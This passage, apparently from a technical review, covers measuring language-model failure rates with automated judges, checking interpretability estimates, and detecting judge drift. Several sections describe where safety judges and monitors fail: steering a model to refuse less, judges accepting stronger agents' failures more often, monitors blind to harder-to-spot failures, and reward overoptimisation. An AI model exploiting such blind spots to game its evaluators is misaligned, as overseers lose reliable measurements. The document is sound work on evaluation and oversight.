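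The sample has a 97.5% chance of missing all of the other 10 failures, which are scattered among 990,000 responses. In that case the estimate is about 90. If the sample includes one of them, it counts as 396 failures and the estimate jumps to nearly 500. The estimate is correct on average because these rare large overestimates offset the usual small underestimates.

The upper bound also gets worse. With 2,500 labels from the low-scoring group and no failures found, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 1,188 hidden failures in that group. A random sample of 5,000 with no failures would have capped the total at 600. Concentrating labels on the high-scoring group improves the estimate of the failures that the judge detects but weakens the guarantee about the rest.

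Researchers can also change how the responses are produced. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful response to one particular prompt. They first make an unsafe version of the model by activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to its internal activations to make it refuse less often. They sample responses from the unsafe version and average

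harm label × (probability under the original model)/(probability under the unsafe model)

If the original model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version gives it once in 10, each occurrence from the unsafe version counts as 0.001. The developer sees the response a thousand times as often, and this weighting keeps the estimate right on average.

Angell and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on 313 harmful requests, without any special wording to get around the model's training, and used an automated judge to decide which responses were harmful. The model's single most predictable response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but 74% of them produced at least one harmful response in 10,000 random samples. Importance sampling matched the estimates from this kind of brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of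 around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. Ordinary rewording of a request could change the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to others.

The method works only if the unsafe version can produce every response that the original can. Angell and colleagues ensure this by mixing the original model's probabilities into those of the unsafe one. This keeps the estimate unbiased, but does not make it easier to find a kind of failure that the unsafe version doesn't produce on its own. If 100 of 1,000 samples came from the original model and the unsafe version never produced the failure, only those 100 samples could contain it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how the weights become extremely large when the altered model gives too little probability to some failures. The estimate can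 then collapse even though the sample contains more failures than before.

Other methods have a similar weakness. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model, but gives more of the budget to partly written responses that seem to be heading for a failure. It identifies these from the model's internal activations, so it would not help find a failure without a recognisable early signal. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that, for the rarest events, importance sampling over inputs often finds no triggering input and gives an estimate of zero. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) says that methods that actively search for a behaviour can miss it by looking in the wrong place, and proposes extrapolating from the probabilities measured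 on ordinary test queries. This assumes that those queries resemble future ones.

A targeted search that finds nothing can be strong evidence of safety if it would usually have succeeded against an unsafe model. In an example by Kaur, a red-team campaign (a deliberate attempt to make the model misbehave) succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. Getting the same change from a benchmark would take about 4,400 prompts with no harmful responses, if the unsafe model's harm rate is 0.1% and the safe model's is 0.05%. If the campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure would not change the odds. These percentages are illustrative, and a developer would have to measure them on models already known to be safe or unsafe in the relevant way.

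## Checking fast interpretability estimates against exact interventions

Interpretability researchers can check a correction method against exact results, because their reference measurement is a computation they can run on every component in a layer of a moderately large model. They can withhold most of those results from the method, then compare its estimates with them. Nobody can check a corrected failure rate this way, because experts will never read all 100,000 responses.

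### The exact effect and its gradient estimate

Suppose a researcher wants to know which parts of a model help it to continue "City: Barcelona, Country:" with "Spain". The contrasting prompt has Beijing in place of Barcelona. Let M be a prediction score, such as the model's score for "Spain" minus its score for "China". Let a be one component's activation on the Barcelona prompt, and δ the amount by which its activation on the Beijing prompt differs. Activation patching swaps in the Beijing value and measures

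exact effect = M(a + δ) − M(a)

Attribution patching estimates this as

estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · δ

The estimate assumes that the score keeps changing at its initial rate all the way to the Beijing value.

*AtP* counts 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a 1,024-token prompt, since each neuron has a separate activation at every token. Patching them all exactly would take 2.7 billion forward passes, while the gradient method takes three passes in total. The paper also describes two common ways the gradient misses a large effect.

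One source of error is saturation. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, divides its attention using a function that is almost flat near 0 and 1. If a head gives one token 99% of its attention, a small change barely alters that share, so the gradient is close to zero. A large patch may still cut the share to 5%, a fall of 94 percentage points, but the gradient-based estimate would be a fall of only about 7.5 points.

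Gradient estimates can also be wrong when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect.

*AtP* proposes a fix for each problem. For saturation, it recalculates the attention shares exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the model. For cancellation, it repeats the backward pass with a different layer's contribution removed each time, then averages the absolute values of the estimates. Removing the layer responsible for the −9 raises the estimate to 10, so the component no longer looks unimportant.

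In an early comparison, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) found the gradient estimates quite inaccurate for connections between components in a small model that completes Python documentation. The estimates explained only 27% of the variance in the exact effects (R² = 0.27) and, judging by the fitted line, overstated them by about a factor of two. But ranking connections by these estimates still recovered known circuits (sets of components that together produce a behaviour) better overall than a slower method based on exact patching. A rough estimate may be enough to find a circuit, because that only requires separating the important connections from the rest.

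The accuracy of gradient estimates also depends on the size of the intervention. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) tested features from sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activations as a large set of features, few of which are active at once. The gradient estimates closely matched the real effects of shifting a feature by a quarter of a standard deviation. For shifts scaled to the feature's highest observed activation, they predicted the size of the effect less reliably but still had the right sign in nearly all cases.

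### Bounding what the estimate missed

Researchers usually run exact patching only on the components with the largest gradient estimates. This shows which effects were overestimated, but it misses components with large effects and small estimates. Those components have an inclusion probability of zero, as unflagged responses do when experts read only the flagged ones.

AtP* offers a diagnostic for these missed components. The researcher sets aside the components with the largest estimates, 1,024 in the paper's example, and then repeatedly patches a random subset of the rest together. For each remaining component, they compare the average effect of the subsets that included it with the average effect of those that did not. If a component raises the score by 2, the subsets that include it should average about 2 higher. A statistical test then gives an upper limit on the remaining effects at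 a chosen confidence level, such as 99%.

Every run provides evidence about all the remaining components, so this is much more efficient than checking them one at a time. If a researcher patched 1,000 random neurons individually and found no large effect, up to 0.3% of all neurons could still have one under the 3/n rule, which would be about 8 million in Chinchilla.

The diagnostic relies on effects roughly adding up when the researcher patches several components together. Interactions between pairs of components bias the comparison in proportion to the share of components in each subset, so smaller subsets reduce the bias. In one of the paper's tests, the bound revealed the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where the estimates had missed nothing large, the bound kept falling as the number of runs grew.

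### Correcting the estimates that nobody checked

GUIDED-AP, which Zhang and colleagues published in October 2026, uses exact measurements to improve the estimates for components that nobody patches. In the main test, each layer of the model Gemma-2-9B had 14,336 neurons and the budget allowed 256 exact measurements per layer. For each prompt, the method works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect from the gradient.
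2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate into eight equal strata, and patch eight random neurons from each. These 64 neurons are the pilot.
3. Subtract the estimate from the exact effect for each pilot neuron, and take the median of these errors.
4. Spend the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates, and use their exact effects.
5. Add the median error to the estimate of every neuron that remains unmeasured.

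This method resembles the difference estimator, except that it corrects individual items and uses a median instead of a mean. It works because many neurons' errors on a given prompt have the same sign. In roughly half of the cases, at least three quarters of the errors in a layer had the same sign. A few neurons have very large errors, which would distort a mean. On one task, replacing the median with the mean reduced the method's advantage from 17% to 5%.

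The comparison method, verification alone, used the same running time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly and left the other estimates uncorrected. GUIDED-AP reduced the average error by 17% on completing a sentence with the right person's name, 26% on completing a fact and 20% on making a verb agree with its subject. With the same number of measurements, 256, it reduced the error by 14% to 18% on Qwen3-32B, where they covered only 1% of a layer's neurons, although the name task there had only ten prompts.

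Zhang and colleagues break the gain down into

benefit of the best possible shift − loss from estimating that shift − error that the diverted checks would have removed

On factual completion, the last two terms reduced the gain by about 0.8 and 0.4 percentage points, leaving a net gain of 26 points. Sixty-four measurements were therefore enough to find nearly the best shift, and taking them away from verification reduced the gain only slightly.

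However, the errors were already small. On a subset of 30 prompts per task, the uncorrected estimates had a total error of 1.4–1.8% of the total effect, and GUIDED-AP reduced this to 0.7–1.2%. Both methods also found nearly all of the ten most influential neurons, so the correction matters mainly to researchers who need accurate values for thousands of small effects. When Zhang and colleagues rescored the same Gemma estimates using higher numerical precision in the model's final step, GUIDED-AP's advantage fell to 10–23%.

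Whether GUIDED-AP saved time depended on the task. It took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the average error below 1% on the name task, while verification alone took 16.4. On verb agreement, verification alone was faster, at 0.4 seconds against 1.3. On factual completion, GUIDED-AP did not reach 1% with its fixed budget.

The most informative control tested whether the pilot was necessary. Verification alone produces 256 exact errors, so a researcher could shift all the other estimates by the median of those errors. The table shows the resulting errors on Gemma-2-9B, relative to verification alone.

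| Task | Verification alone | Verification, then shift by the same neurons' median error | GUIDED-AP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Name completion | 1.00 | 1.93 | 0.83 |
| Factual completion | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Verb agreement | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.81 |

Reusing these errors made the results worse in eight of nine settings across three models and three tasks. The errors came from the 256 neurons with the largest estimated effects in their layer, and they were unlike the errors of the other 14,080. GUIDED-AP calculated its correction from a quarter as many measurements, and a pilot of 16 achieved most of the gain. On Gemma, a simple random pilot did about as well as a stratified one, so the pilot mainly needed to represent the unmeasured neurons.

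This is direct evidence that the validation sample must represent the target population. A developer who made the same mistake with expert labels would have no complete set of exact results to check against.

### Errors that recur across prompts

Researchers often want a component's average effect over many prompts of the same kind. If the gradient estimate for a component is wrong in the same way on every prompt, they can measure the error by patching on some early prompts, then correct the average estimate on later ones without more patching.

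Zhang and colleagues tested this on the attention heads of Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model and task, they took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 groups of calibration prompts, calculated the average error for each measured head, and used these averages to correct the estimates for 100 new groups. On factual completion, the error of the average effects fell by 75% in one model and 79% in the other. On name completion in Qwen2.5-7B, it rose by 52%. They did not establish a benefit for verb agreement.

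The choice of what to measure probably caused the harm again. On each calibration prompt, the method measured the heads with the largest estimates first, so it often measured a head only on prompts where its estimate was unusually large. The head's average error on those prompts may differ from its average error over all prompts. A correction makes the estimate worse if it has the wrong sign or is more than twice the size of the true average error.

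An alternative method supports this explanation. It estimated the curvature of the score (how the gradient changes) for every head on every calibration prompt, so it did not select heads by their estimates. Across the six combinations of model and task, the error of the averages changed by anywhere from an increase of about 1% to a decrease of 46%. On factual completion, the method helped less than the exact measurements did.

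When Zhang and colleagues averaged the same 1,600 exact measurements without using the gradient estimates, the error was 6 to 15 times that of the corrected estimates.

Correcting an average requires different information from choosing which components to verify. If a head's error is +5 on half the prompts and −5 on the other half, its average needs no correction, but an exact measurement would remove a large error on every prompt. The researchers therefore predicted the size of each head's error separately and used that prediction to choose which heads to verify. Compared with verifying the largest estimates, this reduced the error on name completion by 12% in Qwen3-8B but increased it by 29% in Qwen2.5-7B, with 16 checks per prompt and a projected analysis of 10,000 prompts.

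Calibration also takes a fixed amount of time. Where correcting the averages helped, calibration would save time overall only after roughly 500 to 2,700 prompts. For shorter analyses, researchers would do better to use that time to measure their prompts exactly.

### Adding the curvature

In June 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, proposed a correction that requires no exact measurements. It adds the next term of the mathematical approximation:

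estimated effect = (gradient · δ) + ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Hessian, the table of rates at which the gradient changes. For an activation that is a single number, the added term is half the second derivative times δ². When the patch is large, the method can divide it into several steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each. In theory, using five steps instead of one reduces the bound on the remaining error by a factor of 25.

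The table gives some of the results. The error is the average over the five components with the largest exact effects, as a percentage of the range of exact effects.

| Model and task | Gradient only | One curvature step | Five steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, name completion | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, name completion | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B, factual completion | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% |
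| Pythia-410M, name completion | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |

On Pythia-410M, the patches were so large that the curvature at the starting point was misleading, and a single step more than doubled the error. On Gemma-2-9B, the correction hardly helped.

The gradient's error was 61% on Gemma-2-9B, while Zhang and Wang found an error of 1.8% for factual completion on the same model. The two figures measure different things, because they patched attention heads instead of individual neurons, replaced a word in the prompt with a random one, and counted only the five largest effects. An accuracy figure for one kind of component or prompt therefore may not apply to another.

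The curvature term can also help identify unreliable estimates. Zhang and Wang divide its size by the size of the gradient estimate to get a reliability score. On Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 40% of components. These included 89% of those with a relative error above 50%, though only 36% of the flagged components had an error that large. The score requires the same calculation as the one-step correction, so researchers who have the score can apply the correction with almost no extra computation.

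Correcting the gradient estimate for one component takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the component exactly takes one forward pass. In Zhang and colleagues' timings on Qwen3-8B, one curvature calculation took about as long as 15 exact measurements, partly because they ran the exact measurements in batches. A researcher who can run the intervention therefore has little reason to approximate a single component's effect this way. The analysis is more useful for explaining the gradient's errors, which Zhang and Wang trace mainly to the layers after the patched component rather than to the component's own activation function.

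### From single effects to circuits

Even exact effects for every component may not identify the circuit behind a behaviour. Suppose either of two attention heads can supply the right name on its own. Patching one changes nothing, because the other still supplies the name, so both have an exact effect of zero. Patching both would make the answer wrong. *AtP* mentions a related problem, in which later components change their behaviour to compensate for the patched one.

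Zhang and colleagues warn that low error in estimates of single effects does not imply that a circuit is faithful, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour when the researcher intervenes on many components together. Zhang and Wang add that their correction does not establish whether a circuit is complete or contains unnecessary parts. To test a circuit, a researcher has to patch everything outside it at once and see whether the behaviour survives, then remove parts of the circuit to see whether each is needed. Gradient estimates can suggest which circuits to test.

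### Automated scores for explanations

Researchers can know that a component matters without knowing what it responds to. To find out, they often ask a language model to write a short explanation, such as "pictures of lizards", and then use another model to score how well the explanation predicts when the component activates. The reference measurement for these explanations usually comes from people.

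Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, compared automated and human scores for neurons in two image-recognition models. They wanted to estimate how strongly a neuron's activation correlated, across a large collection of photographs, with the presence of what the explanation named. Having three people label every photograph would have cost about $600 per explanation, so people labeled only a sample. To choose it, the researchers used SigLIP, a model that matches images with text, to guess which photographs contained the named thing. They mostly picked photographs where both the guess and the neuron's activation were far from average, then weighted the labels to correct for the uneven sampling.

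This needed about 30 times fewer labels than random sampling for similar accuracy. The crowd workers were wrong about 13% of the time, so the researchers also combined the workers' answers with SigLIP's guess, which cut the cost by another factor of about five. The final study covered 1,000 pairs of neurons and explanations for $720, instead of an estimated $108,000.

They then compared five methods of writing explanations, using 100 neurons from each model. SigLIP had also produced the automated scores, so the fairest comparison uses the version of the human results whose labels did not include its guesses. For one model, the human and automated rankings matched. For the other, they agreed on the best and worst methods, but one method moved from fourth place to second, and its lead over third place was within the sampling error. The automated scores therefore seem good enough for comparing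 methods on average, but this doesn't show that they are reliable for a single neuron.

Studies of language models have found a similar difference between overall agreement and individual scores. In *C²R* (2026), three people repeated the task of an automated judge, GPT-5-mini, for 30 sparse autoencoder features, predicting from each explanation where the feature would activate. The judge matched their predictions 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between the human and automated scores was only 0.74, so the automated scores would explain about 55% of the variance in the human ones.

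When people repeat the judge's task, any weakness in the test examples affects their results too. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) identified eight features with automated scores above 0.9 that did not activate on any of the new text written to trigger them. For three of the eight, the way the new text began may have prevented activation. A high score on existing examples can show that an explanation fits the text where the feature is active without showing that the feature responds to everything the explanation describes.

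Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more basic flaw in the stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2 on Neuronpedia, a public website for such features. In these tests, a language model reads an explanation and a passage with some words marked, and judges whether the marked words fit the explanation. The website had cut most of the positive examples so that the feature's strongest activation fell exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked, without using the explanation at all, scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models. (The stored tests did not record which words were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the website's code.)

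The language models rarely seemed to follow this shortcut, and Chen did not find that it changed which features scored best. But a high score on such a test is poor evidence that the explanation is right, so Chen recommends also reporting the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation. To remove the shortcut, Chen cut passages from ordinary text at random positions and asked a model to predict the activation strength at each word. The model's predictions correlated with the true activations at 0.331 when it was given the real explanations and at 0.013 when the explanations were shuffled. The best rule based on position alone reached 0.015.

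## Whether a correction holds for the next model

In the interpretability experiments, correcting for errors measured on early prompts improved later estimates on one task and made them worse on another. Developers take a similar risk when they reuse an old model's expert labels to correct a judge's scores for a new model. They may already have 1,000 of these labels, and reusing them would save a lot of expert time. But the correction holds only if the judge errs on the new model's responses as it did on the old one's. Its errors can change even if nobody has trained the new model to score well with the judge.

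### Four kinds of change

The next model may fail more or less often, people may ask it different things, and its failures may look different. The judge may also change if its provider updates it or the developer rewrites its prompt. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that deployed systems can drift when their tools, refusal policy or document retrieval system change.

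The table applies the old corrections to each kind of change in the running example. The old model failed 5% of the time. On its responses, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.96, so it flagged 7.8% of them.

| Change | True rate | Judge flags | Rogan–Gladen | Difference (PPI) | Tuned (PPI++) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model fails less often | 1% | 4.76% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.5% |
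| More medical questions | 5% | 9.7% | 7.5% | 6.9% | 6.0% |
| Failures harder to spot (sensitivity 0.40) | 5% | 5.8% | 2.4% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| New judge (sensitivity 0.70, specificity 0.98) | 5% | 5.4% | 1.8% | 2.6% | 3.8% |

As before, only the Rogan–Gladen correction holds when the failure rate changes. The difference estimator still subtracts 2.8 points, but the judge now overcounts by 3.76 points.

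In the second row, the judge has a specificity of 0.98 on general questions and 0.88 on medical ones, and medical questions rise from 20% to 40% of the total. The judge performs the same as before on each kind of question, but its overall specificity falls to 0.94. A developer who had measured the judge's average error separately for each kind could reweight those errors by the new shares, and the difference estimator would then give 5%.

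But the developer has to know which kinds of input matter. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) studied the confidence of twelve language models on four benchmarks. Many of the models were overconfident on some kinds of input and underconfident on others, and such errors can cancel in the overall figures. If a judge's errors cancel in the same way, a new mix of inputs can expose them.

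In the third row, the new model is no safer than the old one, but Rogan–Gladen halves its estimated failure rate. The additional misses lower the flag rate by 2 points (5% × 0.40), and dividing by the old J of 0.76 raises the drop to 2.6 points. The tuned estimate is the closest in the last three rows only because it stays near the old 5%, which is also why it is the least accurate in the first row.

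A new judge is the easiest change to handle. As Fiedler points out, the developer can run it on the responses people have already labelled and recalculate the correction without buying more labels.

### Convincing failures from stronger models

*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured how much a fixed judge's errors vary between models. The main test used 250 real software problems and 35 versions of a coding agent, most built on different language models. Three judges (GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-6 Sol) read each problem and the agent's patch, or proposed code change, and decided whether the patch solved it. The software's own tests supplied the reference measurement.

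Judges accepted between 2% and 95% of failed patches, depending on the judge and the agent, which in the running example's terms means sensitivity ranged from 0.98 down to 0.05. They accepted failures from stronger agents more often. When Li compared patches for the same problem, the average rank correlation between an agent's success rate and the judges' acceptance of its failures was 0.82. Judges accepted failed patches from the stronger half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the weaker half. Eight versions of a different coding agent showed the same pattern on the same problems.

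This evidence is observational, and tests can reject correct patches. If they did so more often for strong agents, errors in the reference measurement would explain part of the pattern. Human reviewers have not yet checked the patches.

Li then looked at 20 upgrades from one version to the next. Without correction, the judges' estimates of the change in success rate were off by 3.8 percentage points on average. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. The correction divides any change in the error rates by J, which was typically only 0.2 to 0.4 for these judges.

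Sampling noise could also make a correction harmful, so Jiapeng Li checked for this with four web agents whose work experts had labelled. Transferring the correction raised the average error from 4.3 to 6.7 points. In simulations where the judges' error rates were the same for every agent, the same correction left the error about the same or slightly lower.

A simple rule for predicting the judges' errors did not transfer from web agents to coding either. With the web agents, judges were more likely to accept a failed attempt if other agents had solved the task. Li predicted the same for coding but found the opposite.

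*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels and found that their agreement with those labels also varied with the model being assessed. People labelled only responses that another judge had flagged as harmful, so the study is better evidence of this variation than of the judges' accuracy on ordinary responses.

### One correction for two models

A developer is especially tempted to share a correction when comparing a new model with the current one while having labels only for the current one. Fiedler proposes first checking that J is high enough for a stable correction and that ΔJ, the difference in J between the two models, is close to zero.

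In simulations, the true accuracy gap was 5 percentage points and J was 0.3 for the first model. The bias of a shared Rogan–Gladen correction grew with ΔJ. When ΔJ reached 0.3, the corrected comparison was more biased than the raw one, and its intervals contained the truth less often. The tuned estimator, with separate labels for each model, kept its coverage close to 95%.

Fiedler also compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice exam. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The shared correction used labels for Qwen's answers only. On biology, the estimates of Gemma's lead, in percentage points, were:

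| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| Tuned, separate labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw scores already put the wrong model ahead. The shared correction increased the error in the estimated lead from 17.5 to 37.8 points with Mistral Large and from 16.3 to 26.6 points with Gemma 4 31B, and its confidence intervals still excluded zero. The problem was clear from the diagnostics, since J was 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen's answers but only 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma's. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections had intervals about 100 points wide. The tuned estimator used the same number of labels as the shared correction and put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead.

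A correction shared between models can be wrong even when the diagnostics are favourable. On mathematics, the two models were almost equal and the confidence intervals for ΔJ included zero. The shared correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero difference.

ΔJ can also be zero even when the judge's error rates have changed. If the judge's sensitivity in the running example fell from 0.80 to 0.78 and its specificity rose from 0.96 to 0.98, J would still be 0.76. The judge would flag 5.8% of responses, and the old Rogan–Gladen correction would again give 2.4% instead of the true 5%. Fiedler's reporting checklist therefore includes sensitivity and specificity as well as J.

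### Detecting drift

The most direct check is to label a fresh random sample of each new model's responses. Suppose the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.60, using a two-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate. If the old figure is exactly right, the developer needs about 36 labelled failures. At a failure rate of 5%, the experts would have to read about 720 random responses to find that many.

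The old figure is an estimate from 50 failures, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the requirement to at least 125 failures, or about 2,500 responses. A change in specificity takes far fewer responses to detect, because most responses are harmless. About 250 random responses would be enough to detect a fall from 0.96 to 0.92 if the old specificity were known exactly.

Drift can also happen between releases, so some developers monitor continuously. A *control chart*, a tool from factory quality control, plots a measurement at regular intervals and signals when it crosses a limit, usually three standard errors from its normal value. If experts labelled 200 random responses a week, the judge's average error would normally be 2.8 points, with limits at about −1.8 and 7.4. If the judge's sensitivity fell to 0.40, the average error would move to 0.8 points, which is well inside the limits,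 so the chart would take about three months on average to signal. A cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations in the same direction, would take about half as long.

Any chart with fixed limits will eventually give a false alarm, and an ordinary significance test will give one quickly if someone repeats it after every observation. In *Who Drifted*, Yitao Li (2026) repeated a standard test at the 5% level in this way, and it raised an alarm in 75% of simulated streams where nothing had changed.

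A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each check, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The developer can look as often as they like and stop at any time. One way to get this guarantee is to track the money of an imaginary gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each new label that drift has occurred. If there is no drift, the bets are fair, and an alarm set to go off when the gambler reaches 20 dollars has at most a 5% chance of ever doing so. The drawback is that the intervals are wider than an ordinary interval for a single check.

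*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) used such methods to signal only when a change makes the model's performance substantially worse. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) added automated labels in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. In each round, their monitor uses the tuned estimator, with a weight based only on earlier rounds, to combine a few new expert labels with many automated ones. It signals when the lower bound on the average risk since deployment exceeds the original risk by more than a set tolerance.

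The limit on false alarms requires no assumption about the judge's accuracy, and it holds through all four kinds of change because every round includes new labels. But averaging since deployment can hide a recent problem. After 40 rounds with a failure rate of 5%, ten rounds at 10% would raise the average to only 6%.

A developer can watch for changes in the judge without buying new labels. Yitao Li repeatedly ran the current judge on a fixed set of items with human labels. Changes in the monitored model cannot affect these items, so any change in their scores must come from the judge. When Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 shifted by 0.07 at most. With 200 fixed items and one re-scored for every five new responses, the monitor detected the switch in all 60 runs on chatbot responses and 50 of 60 on summaries. With 50 items and one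 re-scored for every 20 new responses, it detected the switch in 7% of runs on each task.

For the same reason, this monitor cannot detect when a new model's failures are harder to spot. The judge would score the old items as before while missing most of the new failures.

### Reusing labels or buying new ones

Reusing old labels saves money, and it may be reasonable if the judge's errors depend on features that the developer can observe, such as response length. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) uses human labels of older models' responses to estimate how each judge's bias varies with such features, then adjusts for the features of the new model's responses. This could work for a new model that writes longer responses, provided the old sample includes enough long ones. It would not help with a kind of failure that no older model produced.

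Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, compared old and new labels for correcting the probabilities that judges report. Using eight small open models as judges, they transferred corrections between eight kinds of task, from mathematics to summarisation, and counted how often a correction made the judge's probabilities worse.

| Labels used | Two-parameter correction | One-parameter correction |
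| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 from another task | 34% | 13% |
| 168 from the seven other tasks | not tested | 17% |
| 16 from the new task | 12% | 9% |

Sixteen new labels did better than 168 old ones, though the margins of error for the one-parameter corrections overlap widely. The simpler correction was also much safer to transfer. Another method assumed, like Rogan–Gladen, that only the share of correct answers had changed. It worked in simulations where that was true but made the probabilities worse in 49% of the real transfers. Moving from mathematics to summarisation is a much larger change than moving from one model to its successor, so the danger for a routine release is probably smaller than these figures.

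For common failures, reusing the old correction saves less labeling than it appears to, because the 720 labels the developer needs to check the judge's sensitivity are also enough to replace the correction. Combined with the judge's labels on the whole pool, they would give a new tuned estimate with a standard error of about 0.7 points, even if sensitivity had fallen to 0.60. The old labels would still be useful for choosing the estimator's weight and dividing the new labels between flagged and unflagged responses. Poor choices would make the estimate less precise but would not bias it.

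Comparisons between similar models depend even more on new labels. When Jiapeng Li simulated labelling 80 coding tasks for both versions of an agent, adding the judge's verdicts narrowed the confidence interval by only 5%.

Rare failures are the hardest case because, at a failure rate of 0.1%, finding 36 failures at random would take about 36,000 expert labels. The developer may have to rely on the old sensitivity, but can at least calculate the failure rate for a range of plausible sensitivities. With a flag rate of 5.8% and a specificity of 0.96, the failure rate would be 5% if the sensitivity were 0.40 and 2.4% if it were 0.80.

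## Reward models that are optimised against

When a developer trains a model to score well with the judge, the model's outputs drift towards whatever the judge overrates.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the judge is a reward model fitted to human ratings, and the language model trains directly on its scores. *Reward overoptimisation* occurs when the score keeps rising but response quality levels off or falls.

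### Picking the best of sixteen

Suppose the quality of a model's responses is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. On random responses the average error is zero, so a developer who checked a validation sample would correctly conclude that the average score needs no correction.

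The developer then generates 16 responses to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score (best-of-n sampling). The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 16 normal draws is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the chosen responses have an average score of 2.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so the average quality of the chosen responses is half of this, 1.25. The difference estimator would still apply its correction of zero, and its estimate of the improvement would be twice the real one.

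| Responses per prompt | Average score of the chosen one | Its average quality | Random responses per 1,000 that score as high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.46 | 0.73 | 152 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 39 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 6 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 0.6 |

A regression of quality on score avoids this mistake. In the validation sample, responses with a score of s have an average quality of s/2, so the regression correctly predicts 1.25 for a score of 2.5. This works because responses were selected only by score, so selected responses that score 2.5 are, on average, as good as validation responses with the same score. The last column of the table shows a practical limit. With 1,000 responses per prompt, the validation sample would probably contain no score as high as that of a typical selected response, and the developer would have to assume that the linear relationship holds at higher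 scores.

The tuned estimator uses the same regression slope, so it also remains accurate under selection. If the developer in the running example discarded every flagged response, the flag rate would fall from 7.8% to zero and the true failure rate from 5% to 1.1%. With the old labels, the tuned estimator would give 1.1%, the difference estimator −2.8%, and Rogan–Gladen −5.3%. Rogan–Gladen was accurate when only the failure rate changed, but selection by the judge's verdict changes the judge's sensitivity and specificity among the remaining responses. It doesn't change the share of unflagged responses that are harmful.

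A correct regression improves the estimate of quality but not the choice of response, since halving every score leaves the same response on top. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, found that such a recalibration can make the worst errors larger. They asked a language model to score Python programs without running them, and used the programs' own tests as the reference measurement. After they adjusted the model's scores to match the test results on average, its error on new problems fell by 30%. But the model had been too harsh on average, so the adjustment raised most scores, including those of bad programs that the model already overrated. Among 32 attempts at each problem, the most overrated program's score was too high by an average of 0.52 before the adjustment and 0.76 after it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

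### Outputs missing from the validation sample

Best-of-16 sampling only chooses among the original model's responses, but reinforcement learning changes the model and can make a kind of response that was very rare appear on every prompt.

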